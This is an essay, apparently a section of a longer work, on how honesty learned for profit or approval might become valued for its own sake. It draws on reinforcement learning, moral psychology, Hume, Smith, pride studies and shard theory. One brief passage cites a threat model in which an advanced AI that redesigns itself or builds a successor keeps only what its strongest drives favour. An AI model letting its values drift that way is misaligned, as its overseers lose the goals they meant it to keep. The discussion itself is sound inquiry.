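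Aronowitz distinguishes the expected value of an action from the reward itself, which reflects what is valuable in the agent's environment. A cached value, *Q*, is only a forecast of that reward, so it is not yet an end.

The result is different if honest dealing also brings an internal reward from the trader's own mind. Suppose this reward is 0.6 and begins when the customers' rewards stop. After twenty deals without outside reward, *Q* is about 0.63, and it then settles at 0.6. She will stay honest indefinitely if hiding flaws brings a reward of 0.3, but she will eventually start hiding them if doing so reliably brings 0.8. A larger reward for dishonesty can therefore outweigh a genuine internal reward for honesty.

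Even a stable *Q* does not show that she values honesty as an end. She might deal honestly to get a pleasant feeling, which would make honesty a means to that feeling. Or the internal reward might help her learn to care about honest dealing without being something she seeks. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the difference has to lie in her reasons. The 0.6 is also an assumption in the arithmetic, and a complete explanation has to include where it comes from.

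### How psychologists test for habit

Outcome devaluation is a standard test of whether an animal acts for the sake of a result or from habit. A rat learns to press a lever for food. Experimenters then make the food unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. They return the rat to the lever but deliver no food, so that it cannot learn during the test that pressing now produces something it dislikes. A rat that presses for the sake of the food should press less from the start, while one that presses from habit should continue as before.

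In experiments Christopher Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 food pellets pressed the lever less after the food was devalued, while rats that had earned 500 did not. A cached value can explain the second result. It stores how good pressing has been but not what pressing produces, so a change in the food does not affect it until the rat has new experience of pressing. The effect of long training has been harder to produce in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018.

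A similar test for the trader would remove her need for customers, for example by having her inherit a fortune. If she stayed honest, that would be evidence that she wasn't calculating what honesty would earn her. But it would be no better than the loss of her customers' rewards for telling whether she was honest out of habit or valued honesty for its own sake.

A better test would be a case where her usual act no longer informs the customer. Suppose the next customer is blind. He can't see the flaw when she turns that side of the cloth upwards, as she has done thousands of times. A trader acting purely from habit would turn the cloth anyway and wait for his money. One who cares whether the customer knows about the flaw would describe it or guide his hand to it, because his knowledge is her goal and turning the cloth no longer achieves it.

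### Aversion to the act itself

Cached values may nevertheless explain a feature of moral judgement that resembles valuing an act for its own sake. In 2013 the psychologists Fiery Cushman, in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, and Molly Crockett, in *Models of morality*, separately proposed that people judge harmful acts by more than one process. One works through the likely consequences. Another assigns a value directly to the act, on the basis of what has followed similar acts before. (Crockett adds an automatic tendency to draw back from acts that signal harm.)

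Both apply this to a pair of trolley cases. Most people think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people, but many would flip a switch to divert the trolley towards one person instead. Counting lives favours acting in both cases. But people have learned since childhood that shoving someone leads to tears, anger and punishment, and they have learned no such thing about flipping a switch. Pushing therefore has a strongly negative cached value, which can make it feel wrong even when the consequences favour it.

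The trader's reluctance to lie could have a similar source. Her parents punished her lies, customers resented them, and lying now repels her before she considers what a particular lie would do. Such an aversion may also last much longer than the earlier calculation suggests. *Q* for honest dealing fell because she kept dealing honestly and noticed that she gained nothing by it. If she never lies, she never discovers that lies have become safe, so the value she has learned for lying stays low. A learner that occasionally tries acts at random, as the simplest Q-learning programs do, would find out, but a person repelled by the idea of lying may not.

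This partly protects the disposition without any internal reward for honesty. But the trader might regard her aversion as a nuisance, as some people regard their fear of harmless spiders. The aversion would also disappear if she were forced to lie often enough without consequences. An aversion to lying is compatible with valuing honesty for its own sake, and may help a person come to value it that way, but the two are not the same.

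The proposal also needs to explain which acts count as similar. Pushing is a recognisable movement, but lying can take almost any form, including silence. Learning can attach a value to an act only under some description of the situation, and Aronowitz argues that much depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. In her example, an experienced player of noughts and crosses keeps track of the board and the running score, while a beginner also watches her opponent's face, so the two are solving different problems in the same game. If the trader sorts situations by whether a customer is looking at flawed cloth, her lessons will apply only at the stall. If she sorts them by whether someone will be misled, the same lessons can also apply to her postal sales and her tax return. The way she sorts situations therefore helps determine whether she learns a routine for selling cloth or a general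 disposition to be honest.

### Internalising other people's rewards

Children learn much of their conduct from praise, smiles and scolding. That conduct often persists when their parents are no longer there to respond, although according to simple reinforcement learning it should fade. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) suggest that children learn to predict how their caregivers would respond, and that this prediction then serves as the internal reward.

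They tested the idea with simulated learners. Each learner moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and one green square, arranged differently each time. Turning on the spot carried no penalty, but each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. Reaching the green square had no natural benefit, but a simulated caregiver gave the learner a reward of 0.4 for getting there. The caregiver left after 6,000 rounds.

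By then, an ordinary reinforcement learner had become good at reaching the green square. Without the caregiver, its performance quickly dropped to zero. This is the decline of *Q* on a larger scale, since the learner was now penalized for every step and got no reward for reaching the square.

A second kind of learner also had an internal model of social reward. This was a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numerical connections, and the researchers trained it to predict from the learner's situation and action how much the caregiver would give. If *P* is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when absent, the learner's total reward was

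*U* = *R*ₑ + *P* × *R*ₛ + (1 − *P*) × *R*ᵢ,

where *R*ₑ is the reward or cost from the environment, *R*ₛ is the caregiver's reward, and *R*ᵢ is the internal model's prediction. When the caregiver left, the prediction took over. These learners continued to reach the green square as often as learners whose caregiver had stayed.

The internal model also helped in harder settings. The researchers trained learners on grids with one obstacle and then moved them to grids with five. Learners that could practise there with only their internal rewards, without a caregiver, did better than learners that had to rely on what they had already learned. They did not differ significantly from learners that still received the caregiver's true rewards. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner explain that finding a route requires a whole sequence of correct moves, while the internal model only has to recognise whether a given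 move in a given situation would earn a reward. The model can therefore still be accurate where the old routes fail. Similarly, a trader who can recognise honest dealing could work out how to practise it in a postal business, where her routines at the stall are no use.

In another simulation, a boulder blocked a second player's path to the green square, and only the learner could move it. The caregiver rewarded the learner when the second player reached the square. After the caregiver left, ordinary learners stopped helping, while those with the internal model continued to help in arrangements they had not seen before.

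Internalisation can also go wrong. When the researchers trained the internal model on only a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal rewards rose after the caregiver left, but it reached the green square less often. It had found loops of movement that the faulty model rewarded. Similarly, a person with a crude internal standard of honesty might take pride in blurting out hurtful truths while giving customers a false impression of the cloth.

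Rong and Kleiman-Weiner describe another possible error, which they did not simulate. A human caregiver might naturally praise the learner for moving the boulder, since that completes the learner's share of the work. Unless the learner could infer why the caregiver approved, it would treat moving boulders as the goal and so mistakenly turn a means into an end. Similarly, a child whose parents praise her for admitting that she broke a cup has to work out whether they value the admission, the truth, or being able to sweep up the pieces.

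These simulations show what an internal model of reward could do, but they aren't evidence that people have one, because the learners were built with the model and programmed to switch to it when the caregiver left. That switch also limits how far the results apply to the trader. In the equation, internal reward counts only when the caregiver is absent (*P* = 0). If a caregiver stayed but stopped giving rewards, the learner would receive none, and further training on those zeros would teach the internal model to predict zero reward. The trader is in the same position if her customers still come to her stall but stop rewarding honesty. The mechanism can preserve her honesty only if she treats their indifference as irrelevant to whether honest dealing deserves a reward.

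Rong and Kleiman-Weiner argue that such a mechanism is useful because no person can plan far enough ahead to discover everything that matters for survival, so it helps to adopt goals that earlier generations have already found useful. These goals may be worth having even after they lose some of their connection with the original benefits. More time with a caregiver makes the learner's internal model more accurate but takes effort from both of them, so on their account a learner is ready for independence when the benefit of one more lesson no longer justifies the effort. Like the general case for a settled disposition, this argument explains why internalising values might be useful but doesn't establish whether a particular value is worth keeping.

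### Valuing the whole pattern

The behavioural psychologist Howard Rachlin argued in 2002 that all these theories are mistaken in looking for something that gives value to the single act. His example is a woman who runs into a burning building to save someone else's child. She may get no reward for it, then or later, and she may die. In Rachlin's view, the act's value to her is negative and stays negative, but she values a pattern of acts extending over her life and would risk death rather than break it.

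He compares altruism with self-control. One of his laboratory games can describe the trader's choice. Each time she sells a length of flawed cloth, she gets one point for every honest sale among her last ten, plus 3 points if she hides the flaw. She gets 3 points per sale if she always hides flaws and 10 if she never does. But a learner that compares only the immediate rewards of the two acts will gradually settle into hiding flaws. To do well, the trader has to choose a general way of dealing instead of deciding sale by sale.

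Suppose a long activity takes as much time as *n* repetitions of a short one. For Rachlin, a person faces a problem of self-control if she prefers the whole long activity to *n* repetitions of the short one, but at any moment prefers the short activity to an equal stretch of the long one. An alcoholic would rather have a sober year than a year of drinking, but would rather have a drink now than another hour of sobriety. The choice is also between altruism and selfishness if other people benefit more when the person chooses the stretch of the long activity.

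Rachlin accepts that praise and punishment may first establish the pattern, but he denies that they can sustain it afterwards. A person who can recognise an abstract principle in unfamiliar circumstances can also recognise that nobody will reward her for following it this time. If the trader is perceptive enough to see that silence about the dye would be a kind of lie, she can also see that the tourist is leaving town. This is a strong argument against explaining her honesty towards the tourist as mere carry-over from her dealings with regular customers.

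The theory also gives Mill's talk of parts a clearer meaning. An honest sale is literally part of an honest life, whereas coins are not part of a feeling. Rachlin compares such a life to a symphony. If an hour-long recording is missing its last three minutes, the listener may lose far more than a twentieth of her enjoyment. The trader can likewise value a single honest sale for its place in an honest life, without expecting it to cause anything further.

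The experiments Rachlin cites support only part of this. In one, people playing a game like the trader's made more of the choices that earned more in the long run when the choices came in groups of three than when they were evenly spaced. In another, people cooperated more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when the rounds came in groups of four. Grouping choices seems to help people act on a long-term interest. But the players were earning points they could exchange for money, and Rachlin concedes that no half-hour experiment can reproduce a pattern that someone values for itself over many years.

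He also says little about why an honest or generous life should be worth more than the sum of its acts. His evidence that people value such a life is that they would choose it over the alternative if offered each as a whole. George Ainslie and Nick Haslam replied that the extra value is unnecessary. On their account, a person resists temptation because giving in now would make her expect to give in later, and she would lose the future benefits of holding out. This explains why people look for exceptions that "don't count", such as a drink on a rare occasion or, in the trader's case, a buyer who will never come back.

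Ainslie and Haslam also doubt that altruism is a form of self-control. Young children help others long before they learn to consider the long term, and people sometimes have to restrain their sympathy to avoid giving too much. The woman at the fire may act on impulse, against her duty to her own family, because she cannot bear to imagine the child burning. If they are right, the trader may tell the tourist about the flaw because she finds it unpleasant in itself to imagine his disappointment when he unrolls the cloth at home.

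## What do approval and pride contribute?

If the trader warns the tourist because she can't bear to picture his disappointment, she may not have needed twenty years at a market stall to develop that motive. Most people feel some sympathy for others from early childhood, and most want others to think well of them. This suggests a rival explanation of her honesty, in which social motives like these give her the end she acts for, and the usefulness of honesty explains only why they became attached to it. People in a town that depends on repeat business admire honest dealing, so she takes pride in it. If she had lived among smugglers, the same wish for admiration might have made her proud of her nerve instead.

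### Hume on interest and sympathy

David Hume develops an explanation of this kind in book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He asks why a man who has borrowed money should pay it back. A civilised person will answer that keeping it would be dishonest, but Hume thinks this cannot have been the original motive. We call an act virtuous because of the motive behind it, so if the only motive for repaying were that repaying is virtuous, the explanation would be circular.

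Hume considers three other motives for repaying a loan. Self-interest fails when the borrower can safely cheat. Concern for the public fails when the loan is secret, and is too remote to guide everyday dealings. Goodwill towards the lender fails if the lender is an enemy, or a miser who would never use the money. Hume concludes that justice, which for him covers property and promises, is an "artificial" virtue, meaning that it depends on a human convention.

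The convention of respecting property begins in self-interest. Each person wants to keep her possessions, and sees that she can if she leaves other people's alone and they leave hers alone. Nobody has to promise anything. Hume compares these people to two men rowing a boat, who fall into a common stroke because it suits them both.

As society grows, people lose sight of what they gain from the convention, because one more broken agreement does no visible damage. But they still notice when someone else's dishonesty harms them, and when it harms a stranger, they share his distress. Hume calls this sharing of feelings sympathy, and says that "sympathy with public interest is the source of the moral approbation" that justice receives. People then judge their own conduct in the same way, partly because they extend general rules beyond the cases that produced them, and partly because they sympathise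 with others' opinions of them.

Education and concern for reputation make this approval part of a person's character. Parents see that honesty is useful and that people keep to it better when habit reinforces reflection, so they teach it from infancy. Once people generally approve of honesty, anyone who values her reputation has to make it a rule never to give in to the temptation to be dishonest.

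On this account, the trader could approve of honesty even if it had never earned her any money, because her approval comes from sympathy with everyone who depends on it. Hume can also explain why she cares about honesty in general, since her parents and neighbours praised honesty and not just pointing out flaws in cloth. But concern for reputation gives her no obvious reason to be honest when nobody will find out. Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) gives a partial answer. Because we want a good name, we often consider how our conduct looks to others, and this habit keeps our sense of right and wrong alive.

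### Smith on deserving praise

A trader who surveys herself in this way might want people's admiration, or she might want to deserve it. Adam Smith distinguished these desires in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759, revised in 1790). He says people love both praise and praiseworthiness, which means deserving praise even if nobody gives it. He denies that the love of praiseworthiness comes entirely from the love of praise.

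His evidence is how people respond to praise they have not earned. A vain man enjoys applause for adventures he has invented, but a more sensible person gets no satisfaction from praise for something she did not do. The trader will enjoy a customer's thanks for a disclosure her assistant made if she wants only praise. If she wants to deserve the praise, she will feel awkward about those thanks, but she can be content with an honest act that nobody knows about.

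Smith thinks this desire begins with admiration for other people. We want to be admirable for the same things. To find out whether we are, we have to look at our own conduct as an impartial spectator would, meaning an informed observer with no stake in it. Other people's praise reassures us that we have judged correctly. We need that reassurance most when we are unsure of our merit, which is why, according to Smith, poets worry about their critics more than mathematicians do. The trader is more like the mathematician, because she knows whether she pointed out the flaw.

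Smith also suggests why nature would make people want to deserve approval as well as receive it. If they wanted only approval, they would try to seem fit for society rather than to be fit for it.

Pride cannot explain why the trader thinks honesty deserves praise, because she must already think so before she can feel that she deserves praise for her own honesty. According to Smith, this judgement comes from her responses to other people's conduct, and she need not have profited from her own conduct to make it. Her pride may still strengthen her attachment to honest dealing.

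### Approval as an innate reward

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's motivational systems with a view to AI safety, has proposed that people have an innate "Approval Reward" that works like the rewards in reinforcement learning. On his account, people find it rewarding when someone else, especially a friend or someone they admire, has good feelings about them or what they are doing, and unpleasant when that person has bad feelings. Byrnes says that the same reward can lead people to be honest, to be ruthless, or to wear baggy jeans, depending on the people around them.

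On Byrnes's account, imagined approval also triggers the reward, though more faintly. The trader can picture, perhaps without noticing, how an old friend would react to hearing about the tourist, and feel the reward immediately. Byrnes suggests that people may do this thousands of times a day, and that the resulting feeling is sometimes what we call pride. This reward plays a similar role to the internal model of a caregiver's rewards in the simulations of value internalisation, except that it can also operate while other people are present.

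He uses the same mechanism to explain which desires people regard as their own. When someone thinks about herself, she tends to imagine how others see her, so it feels good to think of herself as having desires that her friends admire. If they admire solitary walks and look down on reading, she will regard the walk as what she really wanted and the book as a lapse. This makes endorsement on reflection a weaker sign that a person values honesty as an end. The trader's endorsement of her honesty may show only that the people she admires would endorse it.

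Byrnes thinks that imagined disapproval would discourage cheating at least slightly, and at least in the short term, even when nobody could find out. Similarly, someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may stay anxious even though she knows it can't escape. But people can avoid imagined disapproval by not thinking about the other person, or by deciding that he is unimportant or an enemy. The brain circuit Byrnes proposes is also hypothetical, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet identified some of the groups of neurons it requires.

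Like any internal reward, approval may be what a person seeks, or it may only have trained her to want something else. Byrnes gives the example of a man who brings Zoe good news. The man might do it so that Zoe will admire him later, or because he thinks it good that she will be happy. Byrnes prefers the second description, though he expects the man to behave much the same way under either. Similarly, approval could have trained the trader to want her customers to know the truth, even if their approval is not what she now wants. She would then value honesty for its own sake, but approval would have trained her to do so, whereas the four-step explanation attributes that training to profit.

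One reader objected that this reward does not by itself explain why people enforce norms. If others approve of honesty, the trader can win their approval by being honest. Punishing a cheat will win their approval only if they already see punishment as a sign that she values honesty, and they could not have learned to see it that way until someone had punished a cheat for another reason.

Byrnes replied that people get angry with those who frustrate them. A girl who wants pizza, for example, might get angry with a sister who is lobbying for sushi. Everyone learns from such quarrels that anger at someone's conduct is a sign of disliking it. A person can then impress a friend who loves honesty by getting angry with a liar. The reader found this plausible, but it means that approval needs help from another motive. Hume's account already includes one, sympathy with a cheat's victims, which gives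 people a reason to disapprove of him.

### Do people feel proud of what others value?

Daniel Sznycer, Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and their colleagues have tested a related theory, that pride evolved to make people pursue acts and traits that others would value. A hunter who makes a difficult catch gains meat, and also the regard of people who may help him when he is hungry or injured. The pride he anticipates is an estimate of what that regard is worth, which he adds to the value of the meat when he decides what to do. Tooby says in UC Santa Barbara's *Pride — Sin or Incentive?* that pride gives other people "some vote" in what a person does. A hunter with too little pride would miss chances to win regard, and one with too much would sacrifice more for it than it is worth. He also has to make the estimate before anyone responds, so he can feel pride with no audience present.

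If this is right, we would expect people to feel proudest of what others value most. Sznycer, Al-Shawaf and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride*, tested this with 2,085 people in 16 countries. They wrote 25 descriptions of acts, traits and circumstances, such as being trustworthy, having many skills or winning a fight. One group of participants rated how positively they would view a person of their own sex and age who fitted each description. Another group rated how proud they would feel if it were true of them. Within countries, the two groups' average ratings for each description had a mean correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. The mean correlation between pride ratings in one country and valuations in others was 0.75. Excitement, amusement and happiness did not follow others' valuations in this way.

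These were mostly industrial societies in contact through the same media. Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018), in *Invariances in the architecture of pride across small-scale societies*, therefore ran a version of the study with ten descriptions and 567 people in ten small communities, including foragers in Nicaragua, herders in Siberia and farmers in Morocco. The mean correlation within communities was 0.66, but it ranged from 0.36 to 0.92, and in four of the ten it was not statistically significant. The mean between communities was only 0.29, and 19 of the 90 correlations were negative. So pride seems to vary with local values more than the first study suggested, as we would expect if communities teach their members much of what to be proud of.

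The original result also held up in a preregistered replication. In *Do pride and shame track the evaluative psychology of audiences?* (2020), Cohen, Chun and Sznycer repeated the first study with 81 students in Hawai'i and found a correlation of 0.90. Of the 25 descriptions, being trustworthy received the highest average rating both for how positively people would view someone and for how proud they would feel.

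These studies are good evidence that people expect to feel proud of what their neighbours value, and that trustworthiness is valued highly, but weaker evidence about why. Nobody had to give anything up, and the participants who rated their own pride belonged to the same communities as those who rated other people. The first group may have expected to feel proud of being trustworthy because they admired trustworthy people themselves, as Smith would say, and not because they estimated how others would react. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to study people who disagree with their neighbours about what is admirable.

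*How pride works* reports that people who expect to feel prouder of something tend to be keener to tell others about it and to demand better treatment. This fits the idea that pride's function is to win regard, but it fits less well with a trader who warns the tourist and never mentions it to anyone.

### Why would cooperation be rewarding in itself?

Natural selection could have supplied the internal reward that kept the trader honest in the earlier calculation. *Learning to Cooperate* (Dridi and Akçay, 2018) models how this might happen.

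In their model, pairs of individuals play a prisoner's dilemma many times. Cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the partner a larger benefit *b*. These material payoffs determine how many offspring each player has, but players do not learn from them directly. Each inherits four numbers, one for each outcome of the game, which determine how rewarding or unpleasant that outcome feels. After each round, the player updates the value *V* of the action she has just taken:

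*V* becomes *V* + *g* × *u*,

where *u* is her inherited reward for the outcome and *g* is a learning rate that shrinks as the game goes on. She usually chooses the action with the higher *V*, but sometimes tries the other. A pair can settle on an outcome only if both players find it rewarding.

Dridi and Akçay first compared four kinds of inherited reward:

| Kind of reward | What the player finds rewarding | How it fares |
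|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Mutual cooperation and exploiting a partner | Can be stable, especially when *b* is small relative to *c* |
| Other-regarding | Any outcome in which she cooperates | Each of the others can displace it, though it can survive in a mixed population |
| Selfish | Any outcome in which she defects | Realistic players can displace it |
| Manipulative | Any outcome in which her partner cooperates | Can be stable under some conditions |

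They then ran simulations in which all four numbers could evolve freely. Mainly two types of reward did well. One made mutual cooperation rewarding and being exploited unpleasant. Players with these rewards can learn to cooperate with one another, and they learn to stop cooperating with cheats. The other type was selfish and accounted for roughly 15 to 20 per cent of the simulated time. When pairs played only ten rounds instead of 150, selfish rewards were the most common whatever the benefit of cooperation, because players with the first type of reward had too little time to learn to defect against cheats.

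The model shows how cooperation could be rewarding in itself for someone who has never profited from it. If the trader inherited such a reward, honest dealing was partly an end for her before she opened her stall. But the reward is for cooperating with people who cooperate in return, as the tourist does by paying her in good faith. Many of the successful sets of rewards also made exploiting a partner rewarding, and in the simulations with freely evolving rewards, mutual defection was on average more rewarding than mutual cooperation. An inherited reward for cooperation could therefore help make her honest with the tourist, but it would not guarantee it.

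### Inheriting a capacity for norms

People might instead inherit a capacity to adopt whatever norms their group has. The economist Herbert Gintis argued in 2003 that this capacity could spread because most of the norms people adopt are good for them. Norms that require sacrifice could then spread along with the useful ones. Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, doubt that this is enough, because many altruistic acts so obviously disadvantage the person doing them that others would be unlikely to copy them by mistake.

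Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson published another model in 2017, in which people decide whether to contribute to a group effort and whether to punish those who don't. Each person weighs her material payoff against the value of following the norm. The weight she gives the norm starts at zero and can evolve. Gavrilets and Richerson found that it rose under a wide range of conditions, and had much larger effects where groups promoted punishing free riders. According to Odouard and colleagues, this was partly because groups didn't have to spend resources punishing people who had internalised the norm. But in the model, punishment could reach every free rider, and the pressure to follow the norm was fixed in advance instead of depending on how many people followed it.

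Odouard and colleagues studied a harder case, in which about half of all acts go unobserved. Their simulated agents live in groups and can pay a cost *c* to produce a larger benefit for the group. Anyone whom others catch defecting loses her share, *B*. An agent knows the probability *p* that others will observe her, and apart from occasional errors she cooperates when

*pB* ≥ (1 − *m*)*c*,

where *m* measures her willingness to cooperate regardless of who is watching. If *m* is 0, she cooperates only when the expected punishment makes it worthwhile. If *m* is 1, she always cooperates. For agents who internalise norms, *m* moves towards 1 while most of the others in the group cooperate, and towards 0 when they don't. Groups also compete, and the more cooperative ones tend to win.

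The simulations started with 2 per cent internalisers, and comparison runs started with 2 per cent unconditional cooperators instead. Internalisers never took over, and averaged between almost none and a third of the population. But when the benefit of cooperation was roughly three to three and a half times its cost, they made cooperation significantly more common, and in most of these cases at least doubled the amount of cooperation beyond what errors alone would produce. They had the largest effect when they were only about 10 per cent of the population.

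Most of the extra cooperation came from agents other than internalisers. Suppose that *c* is 1 and an agent with *m* = 0 stands to lose a share of 1.5. She will cooperate only if the chance of being seen is at least two thirds. If internalisers help to raise the share to 3, she will cooperate when the chance is as low as one third. Internalisers also made groups more extreme, which strengthened the effect of competition between groups, and they helped cooperative groups to stay cooperative. But when cooperation was very common, their numbers fell, because they cooperated at a loss even when they could safely have defected.

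This could explain why a minority of people are honest in private while many others are honest only when someone might see. It does not explain the trader's honesty if she is surrounded by cheats, because internalisers in the model drop the norm of cooperation when most of their group does. These models also assume the internal motive from the start and are used to test whether it can survive, so none of them shows that profitable dealing would produce it within a person's lifetime.

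### How could anyone tell the two explanations apart?

We cannot tell from the trader's honesty towards the tourist whether she came to value honesty through profit or approval, because she can imagine approval when she is alone.

A better test would separate profit from approval while people are learning. Suppose honesty is profitable in one market but everyone there thinks it naive, while in another market people admire it but it earns nothing extra. If profit can lead people to value honesty for its own sake, this should often happen in the first market. If approval is essential, it should happen mainly in the second. Researchers would have to observe how these traders behave in unfamiliar deals with no audience, after the original rewards have stopped. Ordinary markets rarely provide this contrast, because returning customers usually also show approval of the trader.

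Another test would change whose opinion matters to her. Suppose she comes to admire dealers who laugh at scruples. If she was honest for the sake of approval, real or imagined, she should gradually become proud of sharp dealing instead. If she stays honest and thinks they are wrong, her honesty does not depend on their approval. But that would not show that profit made honesty an end for her, because someone who learned to love praiseworthiness in Smith's sense would also stay honest.

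Evidence could also come from people who care unusually little about approval, as Byrnes thinks sociopaths do. If some of them had profited from honest dealing for years and then remained honest in private, even when they knew they would lose by it, that would suggest that a person can come to value honesty for its own sake without much help from approval. If they consistently stopped being honest once it was no longer profitable, while other people with the same experience stayed honest, approval or some other social motive would probably be a large part of how people come to value honesty this way.

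## How might parts of a mind keep the disposition in place?

Whether the trader first learned honesty through profit or approval, something has to keep her honest when a lie would earn her more. In the third step of the explanation, the motives her honesty serves, such as her wishes for income and company, protect it against motives such as her wish for quick money. On this view, her honesty lasts for much the same reason that a town keeps a square many people use, even though one resident wants to build on it.

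### Bargains with one's later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie worked out a version of this idea in *Breakdown of Will* (2001). The parts in his theory are interests, which are desires for rewards that arrive at different times. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he sees the will as a bargaining situation in which these interests partly cooperate but also compete to survive.

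The theory starts from how people discount delayed rewards. Ainslie holds that a reward of size *A* after a delay *D* is worth *A*/(1 + *kD*) to a person now, where *k* measures her impatience. Suppose that hiding a flaw brings the trader 4 at the moment of sale, that disclosing it brings 10 in repeat business three weeks later, and that *k* is 1 per week. Six weeks before the sale, the lie is worth 4/7 (about 0.57) and honesty is worth 10/10 (1), so she intends to be honest. At the moment of sale, the lie is worth 4 and honesty only 2.5. Her preference has reversed, although she has learned nothing new. It would not reverse if rewards lost a fixed proportion of their value with each week of delay.

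A personal rule can prevent the reversal. Suppose she makes a sale like this every week and treats today's choice as a sign of what she will do in later sales. She is then choosing between hiding flaws in every sale and being honest in every sale. Over ten sales, hiding flaws is worth 4(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 11.7, while honesty is worth 10(1/4 + 1/5 + … + 1/13), or about 13.5. She therefore prefers to be honest, even though lying would still be more tempting if she considered only today's sale. If she thinks only five sales depend on today's choice, lying is worth more, at about 9.1 compared with 8.8 for honesty.

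Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma between a person's present and later selves. Each would like to give in to temptation while the others resist. She keeps the bargain only because she expects one lapse to lead to others, so an exception for the tourist would threaten her rule. A rule against ever hiding a flaw is easier to keep than one with exceptions she has to judge while tempted.

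The theory explains how honesty could survive temptation when no one is watching. But a trader who keeps her rule to get 13.5 instead of 11.7 still values honesty as a means.

### How shards form and protect themselves

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, gives the parts a different origin. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in the kinds of situation where it was reinforced. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time, these thoughts become a lasting influence in favour of friendship.

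The brain's reward circuits cannot identify exactly which thoughts led to a reward. According to *Shard Theory*, they might instead strengthen whatever has been active over the last half minute or so and was not active just before. A baby who gets a red lollipop into his mouth becomes more likely to reach for bright red discs. If crying once brought a lollipop within reach, he also becomes more likely to cry, and the two responses become linked. Thoughts that were active only by coincidence fade because reward does not keep following them.

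When a customer thanks the trader for pointing out a flaw, the reward may strengthen the act of turning the cloth over, the thought of next month's rent, and the thought that the customer ought to know. Each could become a separate influence in favour of honest dealing.

Shards can also affect which rewards a person receives later. *Shard Theory* describes a student who dislikes her own egotism and turns down a place at a prestigious law school. The career would pay well and serve many of her goals, but it would keep rewarding her egotism, so she declines while her other values can still outweigh it. Similarly, most people avoid heroin even though they know it would be intensely rewarding, because they foresee what it would do to everything else they care about. The trader might refuse a partnership with a charming swindler because she doesn't want to learn to enjoy his methods.

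The arrangement may not last if one shard grows much stronger than the others. *Value drift threat models*, which concerns advanced AI, suggests that people have many small shards, such as an impulse to eat cake, and a few very powerful ones, such as an impulse to avoid death. If an agent redesigns itself or builds a successor, only what the powerful shards favour may survive. One reader of the essay expected only the most central goal to be stable, and was unsure even of that. If the trader's wish for income came to dominate her, her honesty would lose the support of her other shards and would last only as long as it earned her money.

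### Three motives against one

An invented example shows how much depends on the way conflicts between motives are resolved. Suppose the trader's reputation for honesty is worth 2 points a week to each of three motives: her wishes for income, company and an untroubled memory. One lie would be worth 5 points to her wish for quick money. If anyone finds out, she loses her reputation for ten weeks, and the first three motives lose 60 points in total.

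| How she settles the conflict | Discovery is certain | Discovery has a 5 per cent chance | Discovery is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for each motive | Honest, by 3 to 1 | Honest, by 3 to 1 | Lies, by 1 to 0 |
| A bargain over each sale | Honest: loss of 60 against gain of 5 | Lies: expected loss of 3 against gain of 5 | Lies: no loss against gain of 5 |
| Plain reinforcement | Does what past rewards have strengthened | The same | The same |

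Three motives with a little to lose would block a lie that brought the fourth a fortune, because voting ignores the size of the gains. Bargaining takes size into account, so the motives could reach a deal. At a 5 per cent risk, the first three each expect to lose 1. If the trader divided 4 of the 5 equally between her rent, a dinner for her friends and a clerk to keep track of what she has told whom, all four motives would be better off.

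Plain reinforcement involves no weighing of motives. Suppose she makes one sale a week and learns by crediting that week's whole reward to it. An honest sale brings 6, and an undiscovered lie brings 11 because her reputation is still intact. If she corrects her stored estimates by a tenth of the error each time, as in the earlier calculation, the estimate for lying passes 6 after eight undiscovered lies. A trader who always takes the option with the higher estimate would never tell the first lie. If she sometimes acted on impulse, she could gradually become a liar. And if a customer caught her, this crude learning would lower the estimate for whatever she did during the ten bad weeks that followed, which might be dealing honestly.

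None of the three gives her a reason to be honest with the tourist when discovery is impossible, but shard theory could. Suppose a safe lie to the tourist strengthened her wish for quick money enough to raise the chance of a later, ruinous lie by ten percentage points. Her other motives would then lose 6 on average, which would give them reason to oppose even a lie that nobody could discover.

But a single lie may have much less effect than that. Peli Grietzer argues that reinforcement is gradual, so one rewarding experiment creates only a weak shard. His example is someone who takes ketamine before studying mathematics. Even if it feels good, the person also learns what it would lead to, and established shards that oppose those results can easily overrule the new one. This suggests that the trader's character is more stable, but it also gives her less reason to refuse to lie to the tourist.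 If lying to him raises the chance of a later, ruinous lie by only one percentage point, the expected loss is 0.6, and the lie is worth telling. The argument for refusing is stronger if she meets such tourists every week, since small effects add up.

### Minds as coalitions

In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes treating an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests and try to survive. These subagents bargain with one another and with a general drive to make the agent's goals simpler and more systematic. Outside incentives change each goal's bargaining position but don't dictate the result.

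On this view, early goals can keep their influence as the agent becomes more sophisticated because they gained it when they had fewer competing goals. Ngo says that his childhood goals still affect what he does. If the trader learned to respect the truth at six, that respect might similarly limit ambitions she formed at thirty. Goals also have to adapt as the agent's understanding changes. If a medieval believer whose main aim is to get his soul to heaven concludes that there is no heaven, he has to drop the aim or find a sensible replacement.

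Ngo calls the proposal speculative and raises objections to it himself. He doubts that goals, especially simple ones, can be aware of their situation. It is also unclear what would make an agreement between them binding, since a later self may find an earlier self's promise foolish and burdensome. He suggests that people may keep such promises because someone who breaks her past self's commitments has no reason to expect her future self to keep the ones she makes now. This is close to Ainslie's account of personal rules.

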